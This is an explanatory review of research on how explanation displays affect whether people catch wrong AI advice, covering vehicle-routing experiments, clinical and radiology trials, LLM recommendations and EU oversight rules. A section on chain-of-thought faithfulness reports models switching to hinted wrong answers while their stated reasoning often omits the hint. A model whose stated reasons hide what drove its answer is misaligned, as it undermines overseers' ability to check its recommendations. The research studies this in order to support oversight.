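*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared medium and high detail among 193 people. The software was 65% reliable for half of them and 90% reliable for the others. High detail had no significant effect on rejection of wrong advice. It raised acceptance of right advice from 88% to 94%, counting only cases where people also judged correctly whether the software's information was accurate. It also cut decision time from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100.

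High detail mostly helped people who had the less reliable software. With medium detail, they accepted less of its correct advice than people with the more reliable software, and high detail removed this difference. But with high detail, people with the more reliable software rejected a smaller share of its wrong advice than people with the less reliable software. They had probably learned that checking was rarely worthwhile. Reliable operational systems are likely to have the same effect on their users.

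Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of their experiments. Compared with low-detail displays, high-detail displays on average led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the software more. They did not significantly affect how much wrong advice people rejected, and they made people more inclined to agree with the software in general.

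The pool probably makes the fuller displays look a little better than they are. All four of its earlier experiments found that people told right from wrong advice better with more detail. A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found the opposite, so it can't have been among them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people in that experiment rejected wrong advice less often when they had more detail.

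The participants were mostly students, and they had less to keep track of than real vehicle operators do. They also had unusually good conditions for learning to spot errors, because feedback after each mission usually showed whether the recommendation had been right, which operators seldom find out so quickly.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft examined whether more detail helps people who have to decide quickly. Summarising this line of research, Tatasciore and colleagues write that more detail does not appear to offset the harm from time pressure or a second task. Air traffic controllers often have to deal with both.

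### What did change how much people rejected

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), participants lost more of their bonus for a mistake on missions marked as high-risk. On those missions, they checked the software's advice more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations, but their workload was also higher. With a more detailed display, they checked less and decided faster. The paper counts this as a benefit, but it is one only if the skipped checks would have found no errors.

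The confidence labels also affected how much advice students rejected. The labels were accurate, with "highly confident" recommendations right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" ones 60%. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the weaker label and 64% with the stronger one. But they also accepted less of the right advice with the weaker label, 87% compared with 91%. The labels changed how willing students were to accept advice, but didn't make them better at telling right from wrong. Each label appeared on half the missions, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

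The students could have used the labels better. In 100 missions, someone who accepted all 50 "highly confident" recommendations would have been right 45 times. Making the other 50 choices unaided, at the 82% accuracy this group had in practice, would have added 41 correct choices, for a total of 86. With low detail and the labels, students made about 83 correct choices. A simple rule for when to ignore the software might therefore have helped about as much as the detailed display, although the unaided choices would have taken longer.

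Confidence information worked better in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the software's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some said they did. A grid operator could rarely use such a rule, because a supplier would not knowingly sell software whose low-confidence advice was usually wrong.

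In the two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, letting people choose the level of detail made their decisions no more accurate than a fixed display did. This is discouraging for explanations on request, which many controllers prefer. Participants in the second experiment did trust the software more when they could choose than when they had low detail. Participants asked for high detail on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They asked for it more on missions they found difficult, but not on missions with higher stakes. In the second experiment, 24% never asked for it and 14% always did.

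Telling people to be careful did not help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust seemed inappropriate, the software told them to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not make their use of its advice more accurate.

### Information without a recommendation

The experiments so far all combined the extra information with a recommendation. Proponents of evaluative AI expect people to study the information more closely if the recommendation is left out. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students and the same vehicle task. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Each student saw the same level of extra information throughout, which was either none, medium detail or high detail.

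| | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct vehicle chosen** | 89% | 85% |
| **Seconds per correct decision** | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| **Correctly judged whether the information was accurate** | 93% | 94% |

As predicted, students judged the information better without recommendations, but only by one percentage point, and they chose the right vehicle less often. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Without one, it slowed them down, and they rated their workload higher.

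The software recommended the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions, and students did better than that with or without its recommendations. A less reliable system might reverse the ranking, because its recommendations would do more harm.

The students were also surprisingly good at finding errors. They were right about whether the information was accurate at least 93% of the time, while someone who always answered that it was accurate would have been right less than 70% of the time. Unlike the students in the 2024 experiment, they had to answer this question after every mission. This may have made them look for errors, which a more detailed display alone doesn't do. That is only a guess, because the experiment had no group with the same information but without the question, but a hospital or control room could easily test it.

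Other research is more favourable to leaving out the recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments in which people made choices about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation chose better than people without help, but did not learn anything they could use later. Those who saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion chose better and also learned. Le and colleagues' early test of evaluative AI also had a favourable result.

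The results conflict less than they seem to. Gajos and Mamykina compared giving people only explanations with giving them no help, whereas Gegoff and colleagues compared the same information with and without a recommendation. Evidence alone may well be better than nothing and worse than evidence plus a fairly reliable recommendation. What people learn also matters if they will use a system for years, because a better-informed operator may catch errors that a novice would miss. The students in the vehicle experiments worked for only a few hours.

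A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another, ideally over the option the person would have chosen. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts a person's likely choice and explains how the AI's choice differs. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later decisions without AI more than ordinary explanations did, and decisions made with the AI were no less accurate. A captain who would have chosen airport A could learn from such a display that the weather is better at airport B, which the AI recommends. But the software only explains why the AI's choice is better, so if the recommendation is wrong, the captain sees an argument for it that is tailored to the choice they would have made.

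### Security alerts

A display that shows less can sometimes be more helpful. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) studied people who review alerts about possible attacks on a computer network. For each alert, the display used SHAP values to show evidence for and against every type of attack, but it didn't recommend any of them. It also gave typical values from past alerts so that people could check the evidence themselves.

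The software mainly selected which data to show. It learned to do this by imitating simulated analysts, because records of real analysts are scarce. Thirteen volunteers then classified four alerts with each of three versions of the software. Only one of them had used an intrusion-detection system before.

| | All the data | Only the selected data | Free to switch between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall accuracy** | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
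| **Seconds per alert** | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| **Right about the false alarm** | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| **Right about the missed attack** | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| **Trust in the explanations** | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

People were faster and more accurate with the selected data, but they trusted the explanations slightly more when they saw all the data. The version with the highest trust rating was one of the two with the lowest accuracy.

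All three versions showed evidence instead of a recommendation, so the study doesn't test evaluative AI against ordinary advice. It also doesn't clearly show whether people resisted misleading evidence. The software classified only one of the three false alarms correctly, and the seven correct answers may have come largely from people who followed that classification. Each person saw one false alarm per version, and the version with free switching always came last, when people may have been tired. Singh and colleagues have not yet tested experienced analysts, who might make better use of all the data.

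### Intensive care and a chemical plant

Clinicians can also accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make treatment decisions for real sepsis cases with an AI system that recommended treatments. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored its advice and some trusted it, but many did what the researchers call negotiation, following one aspect of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another.

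A clinician who accepts the advice on fluids but waits before giving a drug has usefully challenged the recommendation, but a simple count of accepted and rejected advice would not capture this. The study can't show whether clinicians rejected the bad parts of the advice. Sepsis treatment varies widely, and patients can die even after the best possible decision, so there was often no agreed right answer against which to judge their choices.

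In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew 12 design patterns from 43 papers on displays for health professionals. One pattern shows a patient's data beside that of similar patients. They based the patterns on the reasons designers gave and on interviews with 12 professionals, then asked 14 interface designers to try them. The review is a good source of ideas for displays that suit clinical work, but a hospital would still have to test whether its own version helps staff reject bad recommendations.

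The problem is much the same in industrial control rooms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, simulated a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms that could flood the operator all at once. They divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups, which differed in whether colours marked the priority of alarms and whether instructions came on paper, on a screen or from an AI system. The AI combined a probability network that represented the plant's state with a model that had learned which actions work.

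The group with prioritised alarms and paper instructions rated the support from its instructions slightly higher on average than the other groups did. This is a reason not to assume that operators will prefer AI, but the ratings don't measure how well each group handled the emergencies. Amazu and colleagues left the analysis of performance for later.

### When checking is cheap

Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that so many displays fail to help people catch errors because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. For example, if software draws a path through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer, which does little to help people check whether it is right. Fok and Weld add that for many tasks no explanation could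 make checking easy.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice with costs and benefits. In a simplified form of their account, checking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

Here p is the probability that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and C is the time and effort the check takes. Suppose the airport software is wrong 10% of the time, a check would catch 80% of its errors, and going to the wrong airport wastes an hour. A check is then worthwhile if it takes less than 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, the same check would have to take less than about half a minute.

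They tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. The results supported it. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. Participants also relied on the AI less blindly when a correct answer earned them more money.

Some of the vehicle experiments fit this account well. People checked more and rejected more wrong advice when L was larger, as on the high-risk missions. With high detail, they rejected less wrong advice when p was smaller, as with the more reliable software. The confidence labels had an effect in the same direction, since "somewhat confident" indicates a higher p.

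The effect of the detailed displays fits less well. They should have lowered C, but people checked less and rejected no more errors. The displays may have made the software's calculation easier to follow but not to verify, because people still had to compare its figures with the map. Fok and Weld would expect such a display to do little to help people catch errors. Alternatively, people may have found checking easier and taken advantage of that to work faster. The results so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

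Displaying the map's figures beside the software's would help to settle whether people accept wrong advice because they don't compare the two. If people then rejected more wrong advice, the comparison was the step they had been missing. Borst and colleagues found that explicit links on a controller's display helped people detect faults, which suggests that this could work.

The verification argument also implies that a display can expose some errors but not others. Marks on a brain scan should help radiologists reject false alarms, but they can't help much with a bleed the software missed, because there is no mark to check. A solution-space display can help controllers find an unsafe heading, but it can also lead them to adjust safe advice, as the MAHALO experiment showed. For sepsis, no display can show in advance whether a treatment will work.

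Even an easy check fails if it covers the wrong things. The pilots who accepted Hanover could easily have checked its runway and weather, but the problem was the traffic, which the display did not show. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the software's errors also came from outside information, and people performed better with fuller displays. A clear list of the factors the software used may make it easier to notice what is missing. But the later vehicle experiments give this idea little support. Some of the software's errors came from omitted hazards, and the high-detail display showed which hazards the software had included, yet people did not reject wrong advice more often overall.

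### Deciding before the advice appears

Designers can also change when the advice appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. People either made their own decision before seeing the advice, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. The 199 participants chose changes to make meals healthier.

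Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that chose displays by user ratings would probably reject the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others.

A rough calculation shows why an early decision can help. Suppose a person alone is right 84% of the time, as students were on the practice vehicle missions, and the software is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent and there are two options, 100 missions divide up like this:

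| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 63 | 21 |
| **Person wrong** | 12 | 4 |

The person and the software disagree in 33 missions, which include 21 of the software's 25 errors. The person can quickly accept the other 67 recommendations, which include the remaining 4 errors, and spend the time saved on the 33. Someone who sees the advice first may never notice the disagreement. In practice, the person's and the software's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a hard mission is hard for both, so more than 4 errors would go unnoticed.

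A person who notices a disagreement still has to decide who is right. In 12 of the 33 disagreements, the software is right and the person should switch, but people often don't. The dermatologists, for example, rarely switched to the AI's correct answer. Singh and colleagues note that delaying the advice can lead to under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who may distrust AI.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found the same drawback among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and considered its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which would have been a sensible way to decide who was right.

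Recording an answer first did not slow the radiologists down, perhaps because they had to examine each X-ray anyway. Deciding first would probably slow people down more where advice replaces most of the work. On the vehicle task, students needed about 14 seconds to make a correct choice on their own and 11 with the detailed display, so deciding first would have used up all the time the software saved. TenneT's planners would have time to decide first in the evening. A grid operator with five minutes before a line overheats might do better to form a fallback plan before any alarm, as some pilots did when they picked Casablanca during normal flight.

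## What changes when the recommendation comes from a language model?

The airport software scores each option on four named features, so a chart can show how much each feature contributed to the score. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, has no such list of features. It takes in free text and often images, and writes its recommendation roughly a word at a time. Software can still colour the words in a patient's notes that most affected the output, but the notes may run to thousands of words, and the colouring would have the same weaknesses as other saliency heatmaps.

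A display can offer other information instead. Suppose a captain asks a language model where to divert, and it recommends airport B.

| The display adds | The captain can check | The captain still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated reasons** | Whether each claim about B is true | Whether those reasons led to the recommendation |
| **Links to sources** | Whether the weather report supports the claim, and how old it is | Whether a better source exists |
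| **Confidence** | Which claims to look at first | Whether the confidence figures are accurate |
| **Repeated answers** | Whether the model keeps recommending B | Whether B is right |
| **Record of tools used** | Which data and calculations the model relied on | Whether they were the right ones |

Agreement between repeated answers can be falsely reassuring. A model may recommend B in all ten runs and be wrong each time because every run used the same outdated weather report.

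The tools in the last row are other programs that the model can run, such as a weather database. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) describe a control-room assistant for power grids that shows each number with its source, tool and time, so that an operator can spot a figure from the wrong source. They have not yet tested it with operators.

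### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The chain is faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. The model generates these steps the same way it generates any other text, and it can produce a plausible case for airport B regardless of why it recommended B.

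Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 models that anyone can download 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should reveal this.

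The models switched in 10,276 cases, and a separate language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young based the test on a 2025 one by Chen and colleagues, which found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient. Because the rates depend heavily on the test, a supplier could easily quote a flattering one.

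The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% with a looser method that accepted any mention of the professor, and 53.9% with the main judge, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An operator might see the professor's opinion mentioned in passing and not realise that it had determined the answer.

The choice of which text to display also matters. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A display that shows only the final answer would hide most of these admissions. But a controller with a few minutes to separate two aircraft can't read the whole chain of thought, which typically ran from about 800 to 3,800 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model.

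*Lie to Me* tests only one kind of unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is a fair objection, since every explanation leaves something out and an omission doesn't necessarily make it false. But an operator would still want to know about an omitted hint that changed the answer.

The operator may supply the hint, as when a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" If the model agrees, its answer may partly reflect the doctor's suggestion. The doctor can check this by asking again in a new conversation without the suggestion, a simple test like the one Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for feature attributions.

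Sometimes the operator can check a recommendation without relying on the reasons given for it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes which lines to switch off when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. Existing grid-analysis software can test each plan before anyone carries it out. Like a solution-space display, this test can expose an unsafe plan even when the argument for it is convincing.

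### Explanations and sources: evidence from lay users

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and sources help people reject wrong answers. In the study, 308 American adults each received eight difficult factual questions, with answers prepared in advance using ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

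| Share of people who agreed | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Wrong answers** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, as highlighted words did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which few of the displays in earlier sections achieved. People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

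The best display depends on how often the model is right. When half the model's answers were wrong, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would be right more often with both than with sources alone, but they would still accept more of the model's wrong answers.

Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may simply click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which links in everyday use often aren't.

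People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). One such answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Only three explanations had contradictions, so this is weak evidence, but Kim and colleagues reasonably suggest that software could find and highlight them.

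### How finely to show uncertainty

An operator can't tell from a single confidence figure which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail with having no display. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. Participants could follow the model's links or search the web.

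The first display showed a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, which the model supplied. The second split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, and showed an uncertainty figure for each in a linked diagram. The third shaded each word according to how low a probability the model had assigned it. This shading is an unreliable guide to factual accuracy, because a word can get a low probability simply when a synonym would have fitted as well.

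Word shading increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

The argument diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked fewer links and searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people shown no uncertainty information. This looks worrying, and Villavicencio and colleagues describe the diagram as steering people away from independent fact-checking.

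The search pattern is more encouraging. With the diagram, people searched for 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong but only 15.7% of those it got right. The 33.9% is almost the same as the overall rate without the diagram, so most of the searches they skipped were on questions the model got right. They seem to have saved effort without accepting more errors, but they didn't catch more errors either. One reason may be that models often give high confidence to wrong answers, a flaw the researchers deliberately left in.

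The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also had its own visual design, and the word shading used a different measure of uncertainty from the other two.

### Trials with doctors

Professionals know more about the task, so they may benefit more from a model's explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

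Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice give only limited support for that conclusion.

| Share who gave the model's first diagnosis | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Both wrong |
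|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare diagnosis** | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| **List of five** | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, mistakes in the reasoning did not make them less likely to follow it. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, but there is little sign that they judged the advice by its reasoning.

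Part of the gain probably came from better advice. The model was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The step-by-step version still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But among cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference, so it's still unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

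The list of five did surprisingly badly. Like evaluative AI, it offered several options, but it ranked them and left out the evidence against each. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The cases with wrong diagnoses also differed partly between groups, which may explain some of the gap. Radiologists rated all three kinds of advice about equally helpful.

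Bad advice from a language model can mislead even doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial's 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. Physicians whose GPT-4o advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice had none.

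A second opinion from other models may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Some physicians also saw a general reminder of the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a traffic light. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

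This is some of the best evidence that a simple display can protect professionals from a language model's errors. The display shows the physician which advice to doubt instead of giving more reasons to believe it. But the trial doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the light. An overall score also doesn't show how many wrong recommendations physicians rejected, or whether they rejected correct ones too. If the three models make the same mistake as the model giving the advice, the light could encourage a physician to accept the wrong advice.

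Doctors may behave differently in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The trial did not test different displays, so it can't show which display would help a doctor notice an error.

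### Conversation beside charts

A chat window lets an operator ask any question, including ones the designer didn't expect. A separate program can work out the answer instead of the language model. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which a planning program calculates which goals conflict, and language models translate the user's questions and the program's answers. If a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the program finds that cooking clashes with the children's match, and the software suggests cancelling the match.

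The researchers tested this with 131 lay users, who had to fit the most valuable activities into a family's afternoon. Half could chat, and the others chose from fixed questions and got standard replies. The chat group rated the explanations significantly more helpful, but their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 out of a possible 27 compared with 20.5 for the others. Although the chat group could ask their own questions, 61.7% of the questions they asked were ones the software had suggested.

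A chat window can also appear beside a chart that stays on the screen. Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025) built a tool like this for French breadmaking, described in *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*. The chart is a Bayesian network, a graph whose links show how the probability of one thing, such as sticky dough, depends on others. Users can add or remove links and estimate the effect of changing one variable, and ChatGPT-4 explains the results.

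Three modellers and one breadmaking expert gave feedback. Some found the chat useful for keeping track of what they had tried, but its answers were too long, and it handled questions about bread poorly. One participant wrote, "I kind of can't be bothered to read so many words." Another wanted a chart to go with the chat's answers. Feedback from four people is useful for a redesign, but it doesn't establish whether the chat helped anyone find a mistake in the network.

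Long conversations also scatter results, so an operator may have to scroll back to find which data a chart used. *Agentic Dashboards* (Lee, Kuo and Ma, 2026) proposes a workspace where linked charts stay in place and an AI agent changes them on request. Each chart has a record of its data, method and assumptions. Designers decide what the agent may do and which checks it must run. In the paper's example, an expert asks how a city's air quality differed in July, then circles the measuring stations along a highway and asks what is different there. The agent enlarges the map, separates those stations from the rest and adds a chart of pollutants.

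Lee and colleagues propose this design but have not reported testing it with users. They warn that a chart can be wrong even if there is a record of how the agent made it, and that the agent could misread a question or change the display without the expert noticing. They also recommend conventional, fixed displays for recurring work where reliability matters most. Most control-room decisions are of this kind, and a display that rearranges itself could slow an operator down in an emergency. An agentic dashboard would probably be better suited to investigating an incident afterwards, when engineers have time to check what the agent did.

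## How can an organisation tell whether a display supports human oversight?

Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, override or stop an AI system. European law will soon require it for many of the systems that make recommendations in hospitals and control rooms. The law doesn't specify how many errors the person has to catch, so an organisation can only find out whether its oversight works by testing it.

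### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's oversight rules for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems, including their screens, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

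Awareness of automation bias is a fairly weak requirement. In the vehicle experiments, telling people to take their time and check carefully did not improve how well they used the software's advice. Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and an operator who rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in late July postponed them. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, the new deadline is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

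The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which largely decides whether a power grid tool counts as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only assists users or optimises performance. A supplier might therefore describe a tool like GridOptions as a way to save money on congestion. White & Case adds that the exception applies to tools whose failure creates no health or safety risk. That would be hard to argue for a tool that suggests switching plans, since a bad plan could set off a blackout.

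The rules for pilots' and controllers' tools will come mainly through EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. Under the European Union regulation, some sectors with their own safety laws, including aviation, are mostly not directly subject to the Act and will get matching requirements through those laws. White & Case, however, gives aviation equipment as an example of the products due in 2028.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (issue 2, March 2024) defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It also sets an objective that the person who receives an explanation should be able to use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests including the weight of each factor and the source of the data. For example, two pilots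 need to know that they are using the same weather source. A captain who could see the source of B's weather score might notice that the report was two hours old.

The paper is less convincing on trust. It lists building trust as one purpose of explanations for operators, and suggests that people with low trust might want more detail before they accept a decision, but their trust may be low because the system is often wrong.

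The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. The latest guidance is a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, 2026. It covers more kinds of AI, as well as operations in which the human is remote or absent.

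In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles on machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, not just on the model.

Article 14, EASA's 2024 objectives and the medical principles all leave the choice of chart open, which is sensible because no design has proved best. But they also don't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch. A supplier could add a SHAP plot, call it an interpretation tool and leave operators no better at finding errors.

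### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as whether the operator has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have operators monitor the system for a set time and see whether the operators detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

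A checklist takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass it. A test needs people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for example whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear answer. But a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. When Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians a biased model, the clinicians' accuracy fell even though they had heatmaps and were free to disagree with the model, which would satisfy several items on a checklist.

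A regulator may ask for less evidence about an AI tool because a person checks its outputs. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. A company that relies on its staff for this verification should be able to show that they catch wrong outputs.

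### Choosing the errors

The test begins with a list of errors that an operator could reasonably catch. For the airport software, it might look like this:

| Error | What the tester plants | Where the captain could find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | A weather score for B from before the fog | The latest weather report |
| **Wrong figure** | A runway score of 0.7 for B that should be 0.5 | The airport chart |
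| **Missing factor** | No suitable stairs at B | A call to B |
| **Wrong priorities** | A weight of 0.1 for medical care when a passenger has had a heart attack | The weights, if the display shows them |

Each planted error has to make the recommendation wrong. With the correct runway score, B's total would be 0.69 and A would win with 0.72, so a captain who accepts B has made a mistake. If the tester instead entered B's flight time as 20 minutes when it is really 40, B's total would be too high, but B would still be the best choice, so accepting it would not be a mistake.

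Experts also have to agree on the right answer beforehand. That is easy for a closed airport and harder for the heart attack, where some might prefer A to C. Many sepsis treatments have no agreed answer, so those cases can't be counted.

Testers can take realistic errors from incident reports and from known gaps in a system. For example, GridOptions' first version did not account for voltage deviations, so a tester could plant a switching plan that relieves the lines but causes a voltage problem. Someone other than the display's designer should choose the errors, because the designer may pick only those the display makes visible and leave out problems like the crowding at Hanover.

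### Running the comparison

An organisation should compare the new display with two alternatives. Comparing it with the recommendation alone shows whether the explanation is worth having. Comparing it with a standard plot, such as feature-importance bars, shows whether it is better than what suppliers already offer. Operators should have their usual sources of information in all three conditions, so that the new display doesn't do better just because it includes extra information, such as a better weather report.

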